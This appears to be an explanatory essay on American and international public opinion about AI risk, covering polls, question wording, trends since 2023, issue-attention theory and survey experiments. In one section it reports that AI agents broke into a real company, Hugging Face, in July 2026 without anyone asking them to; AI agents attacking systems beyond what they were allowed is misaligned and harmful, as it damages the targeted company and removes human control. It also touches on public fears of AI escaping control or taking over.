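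Most Americans still say AI is advancing too quickly when the wording of the question changes. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that also offered "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", 16% were not sure, and only 19% thought the pace was about right, so the extra option seems to have drawn mostly people who might otherwise have said the pace was about right. A YouGov poll for The Economist found that 71% said "too quickly", according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*.

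YouGov also surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more people worried that humans would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. Yet most also thought that the US had to develop AI faster than China. It is hard to see how the US could do both unless China slowed down too, but the poll didn't require respondents to reconcile these views.

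### Which dangers people mean

Many Americans expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but only 49% thought it was bad for them personally. The gap is much wider for jobs. While 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, only 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their own job obsolete (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Similarly, in the CBS poll, more workers thought AI would make their job easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

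The contrast between AI's personal benefits and its perceived harm to society is clearest among young people. Ipsos found that 65% of Americans under 30 thought AI was bad for society, a higher share than in any older group. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) reported a January poll of registered voters in which 45% of those under 30 said AI had helped them and 28% said it had harmed them. A student can find a chatbot useful for her coursework and still fear that AI will leave her without a career.

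Many people also distrust the companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies and developers wanted more power for themselves. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. At least about half of the sample must therefore have thought the companies were trying both to replace workers and to make these advances.

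People mention loss of control less readily than jobs, but it worries them when it comes up. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was that driverless trucks running day and night on the interstate would take jobs like his. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading.

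Americans agreed, on the whole, that AI was dangerous, but most said they worried about it little or not at all, according to a 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies which causes do the most good. Its Pulse project questioned about 5,600 US adults between February and April. Of these, 37% said they worried about AI's impact "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all". Roughly half of the sample also rated several statements on a scale from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree). The statement that AI poses severe dangers scored 1.2 on average, and one that favoured speeding AI up scored −0.3.

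People who work on AI risk have long disagreed about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and lost privacy, or the reverse. The public doesn't seem to have taken sides. In the same survey, people who agreed more with one kind of concern also tended to agree more with the other. To test this, Rethink Priorities showed half of the people who rated the statements a version that simply raised the ethical problems, and the other half a version that ranked those problems above more speculative harms. Agreement was 1.4 for the simple version and 1.0 for the comparison.

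In June 2023 Rethink Priorities studied reactions to a one-sentence public statement, signed by many AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of those who rejected the statement said that other threats were more imminent. A person can make that objection without thinking that extinction from AI is impossible. If short timelines are right, better information could also answer it. Someone who ranks AI below nuclear war because she thinks the danger is fifty years away has a reason to reconsider if it may be only five years away.

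In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, a majority of Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, though some thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. In the YouGov poll for The Economist, 51% said AI was evolving faster than they had expected. It is less clear whether people connect this progress with a date by which anyone would have to act.

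### Where AI ranks

A question that doesn't mention an issue is the hardest test of its salience. Gallup regularly asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In February 2026, 29% of adults named some aspect of government or politics, 20% named immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation or high prices. AI wasn't among these leading answers. The poll predates the summer's security incidents, however, and its categories are broad, so someone angry that Congress hasn't regulated AI might well answer "the government", which Gallup could count under politics.

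The Associated Press and NORC let people name up to five issues for the government to work on, which gives a concern such as AI risk more chance of being mentioned. Familiar issues still stood out in December 2025, when about four in ten people named health care and about a third mentioned the cost of living, according to AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

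In April, Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults how big a problem each item on a list is for the country (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation*). Pew's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 74% called the role of money in politics a "very big problem", 73% said so of the affordability of health care, and 66% of inflation. The thirteen problems that the appendix tracks over the years, from drug addiction to terrorism, don't include AI.

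Only 36% of Pew's respondents called unemployment a very big problem. A month earlier, 70% of Americans had told Quinnipiac University that AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). Many people must therefore expect AI to leave fewer jobs without thinking that unemployment is a very big problem now. This seems reasonable if the job losses haven't happened yet. It also suggests why an issue can worry people for years before it affects how they rank the country's problems.

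AI does better when pollsters put it on a list of election issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives results from AP-NORC's October survey of 1,119 adults and from Gallup's survey of registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers registered voters too. The pollsters set the bar at different heights:

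| Pollster | How important an issue had to be | AI | An issue that ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Among the most important in my vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |
| Pew | Very important to my vote | 44% | The economy, 84% |
| Gallup | Extremely important to my vote | 30%, for data-centre construction | The war with Iran, 47% |

AI came eleventh of sixteen issues on Pew's list, just behind gun policy and abortion and slightly ahead of climate. That is a respectable rank for a subject that hardly any candidate would have mentioned four years earlier. 54% of Democrats called it very important, compared with 34% of Republicans. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, since *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that Democrats placed greater importance on most issues this year. Ranking the issues within each party removes some of this effect, and in Pew's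 data AI then comes ninth for Democrats and twelfth for Republicans.

In the AP-NORC results, about 80% of adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 35% count AI among the most important issues in their vote. Even if all of that 35% are also in the 80%, at least about 45% of adults think government action is highly important but don't count AI among their main voting issues, which is more than the share who do.

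Americans rank AI far higher among their fears than among their reasons to vote. In a spring 2026 Chapman University survey of what Americans fear, AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. Climate change, cyberterrorism and running short of money all ranked lower. The survey lists several fears about AI, which gives AI more chances to rank high, and the one in third place is partly about politics. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, so people who distrust politicians may have been quick to believe that AI would make politics worse.

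Another reason for the difference is that even people who care most about AI can't express that with their vote if they think neither candidate would handle it better. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to deal with it. The low salience of AI in an election may therefore reflect what the parties offered as well as what the public wanted.

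### Data centres on the ballot

When candidates did differ, it was usually over data centres, which house the computers companies need to train and run AI. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building more of them in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, about three times as many disliked such leaders as liked them.

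Exit polls in November suggested that AI had become a major election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Prices and corruption mattered more. More than half of midterm voters in a separate Associated Press survey called government corruption "crucial" to their vote, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

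CBS's item combines AI with data centres, so it is unclear how many of these voters had AI itself in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, people who opposed a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs, water and noise, which are unrelated to whether a company can control its models. If developers built quieter centres and paid for their own power stations, much of the opposition might disappear without any reduction in the risks from advanced AI.

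Views on AI and on data centres overlap somewhat, however. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that dislike of AI and dislike of data centres are two distinct forms of opposition to the same thing. This seems fair, since people who are uneasy about AI in general can object to a particular data centre, which a county board can refuse.

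The issue's effect on the results is harder to determine. Democrat Sherrod Brown, who made data centres central to his campaign, won a Senate seat in Ohio with the support of voters who opposed having a data centre nearby. But CBS News (2026) reported on election night that he also led by a wide margin among people who rated the economy badly. Many voters probably belonged to both groups and would have chosen Brown regardless of the data centre issue.

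### Other countries

People in many countries worry about AI, but Americans are unusually pessimistic about it. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. This put it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. Common fears included losing jobs, losing control of advanced systems and misuse by bad actors, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

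On balance, people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. People in Nigeria were the most positive, followed by those in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media links pessimism in richer countries to fears for office and entry-level jobs, and optimism in poorer ones to hopes of economic growth. Public pessimism should make regulation easier to pass in the United States, whose companies lead the field. Public First didn't survey China, the other country whose policy on advanced AI matters most.

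Gallup's worldwide survey shows how much AI's ranking depends on the question. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. It asked them to name their country's most important problem. The top answers in Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) were the economy, work, governance and safety. Public First asked about a specific list of worries, and about the next five years instead of today. Both differences raise AI's ranking, because people recognise it as a danger when they see it on a list and expect most of the harm to come later.

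The surveys took place at different times and in different sets of countries, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

### How much weight the answers can bear

Poll wording causes the most confusion on the subject of extinction. Talking Points Memo cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would lead to human extinction, nearly double the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a "high risk". Most of the difference arises because the 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate". Another 20% saw a "significant risk" and 17% thought extinction "almost certain", for a combined 37%, which is close to ABC's figure.

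The 17% figure is somewhat doubtful. If one American in six really thought AI was almost certain to end the human race, it would be odd for AI to rank eleventh among election issues. Some of these respondents may believe it and think voting won't help, but others probably chose the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI.

The answers a survey offers also affect the results of milder questions. ABC's respondents had to call AI good or bad for society, and 57% said bad. Fewer people give negative answers in surveys that let them avoid the choice. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be negative, 17% expected it to be positive, and about four in ten said neither. Reuters and Ipsos found 39% negative and 11% positive in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three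 in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

The forced choice raises the negative share, but it raises the positive share more. ABC's negative share is 15 points higher than Annenberg's, and its positive share is 25 points higher. The questions and dates also differ, so this is only a hint that people without a firm opinion lean slightly towards liking AI. It does suggest that a majority against AI depends partly on counting people who would rather not have answered.

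Support for a pause is even more sensitive to wording. Just under two-thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, while very few people in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI completely. A conditional pause sounds temporary and prudent, whereas "stop" sounds permanent. But if nobody can yet prove that an advanced system is safe, the pause might last a very long time, and the people who backed it may not have realised this.

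The order of questions can also affect answers, according to the Fox News poll's note on methods. Someone who has just rated hacking and job losses as high risks may rate extinction high too, or may decide that it is far-fetched by comparison. Pollsters could measure the effect by asking half the sample about extinction first. With a third of the public on one side of the question, even a ten-point shift would change how people describe the result.

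Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative but not very common. In the ABC poll, 17% of adults called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% called it "extremely" good. Opposition to data centres is more intense. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and that 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

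Familiarity with AI may not make people's opinions about it much better informed. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August. One of the researchers, Ognyanova, concluded that using AI appears to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge. The Chapman survey found that heavy users worry less about AI. They may have learned that it is safer than others think, or they may just have got used to it. People who already liked AI were also probably more willing to start using it.

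The largest gap in the polling is how much people would give up for AI safety. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed its development. But most people who say AI is moving too fast would regard slower development as a benefit, so their support doesn't show that they would make a sacrifice. A better test would name a sacrifice that respondents would notice, such as higher taxes to pay for inspectors or a two-year wait for a new cancer drug, and vary its size between random groups. If support fell from 86% to 40% as the sacrifice grew, for example, politicians would know how much of that support they could rely on.

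The fight over data centres is the closest thing to such a test so far. Earlier CBS polling found that more people thought a data centre would help local tax revenue than thought it would hurt it, but large majorities opposed one anyway. So Americans will give up money to keep something they dislike out of their neighbourhood. Whether they would do the same to make an AI model in another state safer is still unknown.

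## How attention to AI risk has changed over time

The argument for early safety work assumes that attention to AI risk won't rise in time by itself. A single poll can't test that assumption, because measuring change takes at least two surveys with the same question. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that such data is rare, since most AI opinion surveys cover only one moment.

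Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest a trend that never happened. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% expecting more harm. Responses to a repeated question show that Americans cooled toward AI in the spring of 2023, but combining these two polls would suggest that they warmed to it. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink Priorities suspects made people imagine something hostile.

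### The jump in 2023

The longest series on general feelings about AI comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the results of all six surveys:

| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
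| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of people who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 points, mostly because fewer people had mixed feelings. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and sampling error could explain differences that small. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The ratio had already passed five to one by August 2023.

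In 2021, Pew asked a longer question about "computer programs" that learn to do human tasks. The answers barely changed when Pew switched to a shorter question, so the difference in wording probably had little effect.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two weeks before Pew's second survey, and most respondents had probably never used it. By the third survey, ChatGPT had spread widely and two public warnings had appeared. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The timing suggests that some combination of these events caused the jump, but Pew's surveys are too far apart to separate their effects.

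When Rethink Priorities asked Americans what might cause human extinction, without offering them a list, 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% did in April 2023. The share had nearly doubled before anyone signed the extinction statement. The pause letter, which was a month old by the April survey, may have contributed, and so may ChatGPT.

Even after that increase, most people gave AI risk little thought. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in April 2023 and estimated that 72% of the population worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. When respondents were asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

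### After the jump

Concern about human extinction from AI fell after the warnings of 2023, which is consistent with those warnings having raised only a brief alarm. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. When it asked again at the end of 2024, the share was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Concern then rose between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

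Part of the fall may come from how YouGov ran the polls. The 2023 question was the last of three in a short survey run weeks after the pause letter, and the earlier questions may have made people more worried. YouGov also surveys a panel that people choose to join. Roser leaves such polls out of his review because they can be very inaccurate, although a constant bias would distort the level of concern more than the change in it.

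Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, which use a randomly recruited sample, show a similar dip. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026. Semafor describes the latest result as a turn for the worse after two years of improving attitudes. Pew's series shows no dip. Pew asks about AI in daily life, which can still make people uneasy after they stop thinking about extinction. Its question also offers a middle answer, which may hide some small changes of opinion.

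People may have become less worried about AI because they grew more familiar with it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. But the share kept rising, to 44% in 2026, when views of AI were getting worse, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

Young adults have become more concerned about AI despite Pew's flat total. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024, according to Anadolu's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes (2026), in *Pew*, reports that it reached 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Among people aged 30 and over, the rise came mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

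Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the adult population, so a 16-point rise in concern among them between 2024 and 2026 should have raised the national figure by about 3 points. It rose by only one, so concern among older adults must have slipped from roughly 54% to 51%, a drop close to the margin of error. The national figure has barely changed since 2023, which obscures the rapid rise in concern among young adults, the group that uses AI tools most.

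### The rise that began before July 2026

People who follow AI closely might assume that opinion turned when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of the evidence for a turn is older than that:

| Question | Pollster | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is likely to eliminate my job within five years | Gallup, quarterly survey of workers | 15% | 18% (February) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% | 55% (March) |
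| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% | 70% (March) |
| I am very or somewhat concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | Quinnipiac | 21% | 30% (March) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup and Bentley | 31% | 39% (May) |
| I worry that technology could soon make my job obsolete | Gallup, annual survey of workers | 20% | 27% (August) |

Gallup asked only the last of these questions after the breach. LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026) describes the survey of workers in the first row. That survey had 23,717 respondents and a margin of error of 0.9 points, so even a three-point rise is unlikely to be chance.

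The 11-point increase in the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good came partly from people making up their minds. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm, 38% expected more good and 18% gave no opinion (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, which leaves 11% with no opinion. The undecided share therefore fell by 7 points, and the share expecting more good fell by 4. This suggests that some people who had no view of AI in 2025 had begun to pay attention to it, and that most of them expected harm.

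Jobs are the clearest theme in these results. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of workers concerned about their own jobs fell from 24% in 2023 to 21% in 2025, then rose to 30%. In Gallup's annual survey, the share of workers worried about technology rose from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2025, then by another seven points in a single year. Saad found that worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower wages stayed about the same over that year, so the increase doesn't look like a general fear of recession.

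The share of workers with a college degree who worried about technology taking their jobs rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2026. ChatGPT, which can write reports and code, seems to have started the rise. Gradual changes in what AI can do may therefore affect opinion for longer than a single incident does.

Attention that comes from worry about jobs is only partly useful to people concerned with existential risk. A worker who fears for her job has a reason to follow AI news and support regulation, but she may want a tax on automation more than a test for whether a model deceives its developers. Polls about jobs show increasing attention to AI, but not necessarily to the danger of losing control of it.

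### What the breach and the warnings added

The summer and early autumn of 2026 were an unusually good test of whether events change opinion. The breach showed that AI agents could attack a real company without anyone asking them to. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for coordination on the speed of AI development. That same month, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction.

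Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans during these events. In their survey that ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, The Straits Times reported. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar one, only a change of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to be due to chance. The rise may be real, but it is too small to show that the warnings had an effect.

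More surprisingly, concern about existential risk barely changed. In October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025, before the breach, a resignation, and a call by the head of a leading AI company to slow down.

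The survey could detect a change in opinion. Over the same fourteen months, the share of voters who thought the US government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. By March, as Birnbaum noted, there were reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and these are a plausible cause of the increase.

One possible explanation is that the breach only confirmed what most people already believed. The published figure counts everyone who agrees, regardless of how strongly, so it wouldn't rise if people who told Reuters in 2025 that AI could get out of control felt more strongly about it in 2026. Those who disagreed may have treated the breach as an ordinary hacking story. Alternatively, concern may have dropped in the spring before the summer's events raised it again. Two polls fourteen months apart can't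 rule this out.

YouGov's surveys give a different impression. Its September poll for The Economist appeared under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. Questions about how serious AI's risks are may detect that people's worries are growing stronger when Reuters' question does not. People could also reasonably become more worried about risks they can see, such as hacking, without changing their view of humanity's long-term prospects.

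### News, searches and what they would measure

Most of these polls measure concern. The best direct evidence on attention is September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and "followed" could mean reading one headline. Even so, much of the public apparently noticed the warnings within days, while answers about AI's effect on society hardly changed.

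Counts of news stories and internet searches would show such surges much better than annual polls do. If interest in AI risk tripled for two weeks after the pause letter and then collapsed, Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023 would have missed it. Story and search counts measure what editors choose to publish and what people want to look up, but not whether readers were frightened, reassured or uninterested.

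Searches for "AI" could rise steeply without any increase in interest in the risks, because many people who search for the term are looking for a chatbot. The share of people who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. Searches for "AI extinction" or "AI takeover" would be a better measure, though a popular film could also increase them.

Google Trends, a common source for this data, also makes it hard to compare charts downloaded at different times, because it sets the period with the highest share of searches to 100 and scales the rest to match. Suppose searches about AI risk peaked in May 2023, then reached twice that share of all searches in September 2026. A chart downloaded in 2024 would put the 2023 peak at 100, while one downloaded after September 2026 would put it at 50. A reader comparing them might think that interest in 2023 had been revised downwards, when only the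 scale had changed.

To test whether events bring lasting attention, a researcher could compare weekly search counts from the month before each event with those from the third and sixth months after it. If searches returned to their old level within three months while concern in the polls stayed high, the public would have formed an opinion and stopped looking for information, which can't be distinguished from continued interest using polls alone.

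### Downs's cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" that he thought many public problems go through. At first, only specialists care about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is confident of a quick solution. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot of money or require sacrifices from large groups, and many become discouraged or bored. Attention falls, often because another problem is starting to alarm the public. Finally, attention stays low, with occasional revivals.

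Downs's cycle predicts that the 2023 concern about AI should have faded as the costs of acting on it became clear. The YouGov and Gallup-Bentley results partly fit this prediction, since both fell after 2023. Pew's series doesn't, because concern reached a higher level and stayed there for three years. The 2026 rise doesn't refute the theory, since Downs expected revivals, but a theory that allows for both decline and recovery is hard to test with three or four surveys.

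There is stronger evidence for the decline than for Downs's explanation of it. Between 2023 and 2025, few Americans had to give up anything for AI safety, so they had little chance to be put off by the sacrifices. They may have relaxed because the predicted disaster hadn't happened or because chatbots turned out to be useful for homework. Testing his explanation properly would require a survey that asked people whether they had lost interest, and why.

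Downs also thought the cycle applied mainly to problems that most people don't suffer from directly. Existential risk from AI is an extreme case, since nobody suffers from it until it is too late. But if AI starts to replace large numbers of workers, they will feel the problem directly, whether or not the news covers it. Attention to AI and jobs could therefore keep growing while attention to extinction risk rises and falls with the news.

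Public attention to a risk can fall a long way, as it has for terrorism. In October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's top problem in a Gallup poll. In August 2026, fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). At a constant rate of decline, the share would have halved about every four and a half years, though the real decline was probably less smooth.

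By coincidence, YouGov's figure for concern about AI ending the human race fell at about the same rate, from 46% to 36% in twenty months. At that rate, a surge of attention would still have over 60% of its strength after three years. For anyone who expects very capable AI by 2029, attention that fades over decades might last long enough to be useful. Someone preparing for 2050 would have to plan for several surges with long quiet periods between them.

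The comparison with terrorism has limits, because Gallup asks people to name the top problem, while YouGov asks about concern. Many Americans who no longer name terrorism as the top problem would still say it worries them if asked. AI hasn't yet had a surge like terrorism's. It has never come close to 46% on a question like Gallup's, and only 6% of voters listed it among their top two issues in the late spring of 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

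Attention to terrorism could fall after September 2001 because no later attack in the United States killed as many people. But AI companies release more capable models every few months, and each release could lead to an incident. Frequent incidents could keep people alert, or they could make AI accidents seem as normal as data breaches already do.

Polls since October can't yet show whether the public interest of 2026 is fading. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll ended only about two weeks after the September one and asked different questions. Several other autumn surveys, including the AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), will be useful baselines when pollsters repeat the same questions. If AI follows Downs's cycle, the share of people who want slower development should fall in 2027, especially if Congress debates a law with visible costs.

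### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event before AGI arrives will make everyone agree that it is close. In his view, individual researchers may become convinced, but no signal will make it socially safe for all of them to say so and act together.

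His argument starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is good evidence of a fire, but people who see others sitting calmly may decide that it is harmless, or fear looking foolish if they react. A fire alarm solves the problem because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it.

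Yudkowsky thought that each new AI result would persuade some people and leave others saying that the hard part was still decades away. He expected even leading experts to misjudge how long it would take, and cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901, two years before they flew, that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

The record since 2023 mostly supports Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would keep disagreeing about when advanced AI will arrive. ChatGPT probably did more than any other product to move researchers' forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence earlier. Yet forecasts for very capable AI still span more than two decades, and the researchers Cybernews polled in October 2026 disagreed even about whether AGI already exists. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on one test didn't settle that question. Yudkowsky will have been right if the disagreement lasts until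 a system can do nearly every job.

However, his prediction is hard to test before then. It would hold if an event produced no agreement, or if it persuaded only half the field. Only near-universal agreement that AGI is close would refute it, and he could reply that the agreement came too late if AGI had already arrived. The argument would be easier to test with a threshold, such as 80% of researchers expecting AGI within five years while it is still at least a year away.

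Applying his argument to the public is harder still. If ordinary people were behaving like the subjects in the smoke-filled room, many would be privately worried but think that others were calm. Rethink Priorities tested something close to this in April 2023. It asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years, and what share of the population they thought would call this at least moderately likely. People tended to overestimate that share, which was about 9%. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%.

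People therefore overestimated how worried others were about extinction. This is weak evidence against the idea that the American public was hiding its fears. Rethink Priorities suggests instead that some respondents were reluctant to admit their own belief and revealed it when they guessed what others believed. People also tend to overestimate small percentages. Repeating the poll, which is over three years old, would show whether the breach and the warnings changed what people think others believe.

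The October 2026 result is consistent with the lack of an alarm, since the share of voters who thought AI could threaten humanity didn't change after a widely reported incident. But that share was already 62%. A majority can believe that something is dangerous without agreeing on when the harm will come, and governments often act without knowing when it will, as they did with seat-belt laws.

Attention can therefore rise enough to change policy even if Yudkowsky is right that no event will produce agreement about timing. The polls don't show whether voters see any urgency, because none of the repeated questions covers when Americans expect AI that could escape human control. A pollster could cheaply add such a question and also ask when respondents think most other people expect it. If the expected dates moved closer together after the next serious incident, and people knew that others had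 changed their minds too, the incident would have worked at least partly as a fire alarm.

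## Experiments on what changes people's concern

When concern rises after an incident, pollsters can't tell how much of the rise the incident caused, because other things happened in the same months. Researchers can learn more by giving different information to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Most such experiments on AI vary which danger people hear about, but one varied the date.

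### Telling people when

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, from software engineering and legal work to teaching and nursing. The text gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their opinions on policies such as a universal basic income, retraining and limits on automation.

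Shorter timelines generally raised neither worry about job loss nor support for any of these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a date, when pooled, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same policy views. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

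These results don't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones, because one date can have a statistically significant effect and another not, even when the difference between them is due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that a nearer date has no large effect, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect, because the groups were fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had 610 people, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 4 points.

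### Why a nearer date might not matter

The respondents may not have believed the dates they read. The dates hardly changed their own forecasts of when jobs would disappear, so Menon and Zhang tested the effect of announcing a short timeline more than the effect of believing in one. For example, if one reader in five accepts the date, and worry among those readers rises by 20 points, the group average rises by only 4, which this experiment would probably not detect.

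People may also believe a warning without changing their politics. In 2022 Zhang published *No Rage Against the Machines*, whose subtitle states that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. People's opinions of a basic income probably depend more on their views of taxes and welfare than on when a machine could do their jobs. Real automation does seem to affect politics, though it doesn't always lead to demands about technology. *AI labor politics* cites research that links the spread of industrial robots to support for the far right and economic nationalism, as well as studies that found no backlash against the machines themselves.

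Policy views can change even when worry doesn't, which suggests that concern and demand for government action are less closely connected than campaigners tend to assume. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk afterwards and liked the technology better, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

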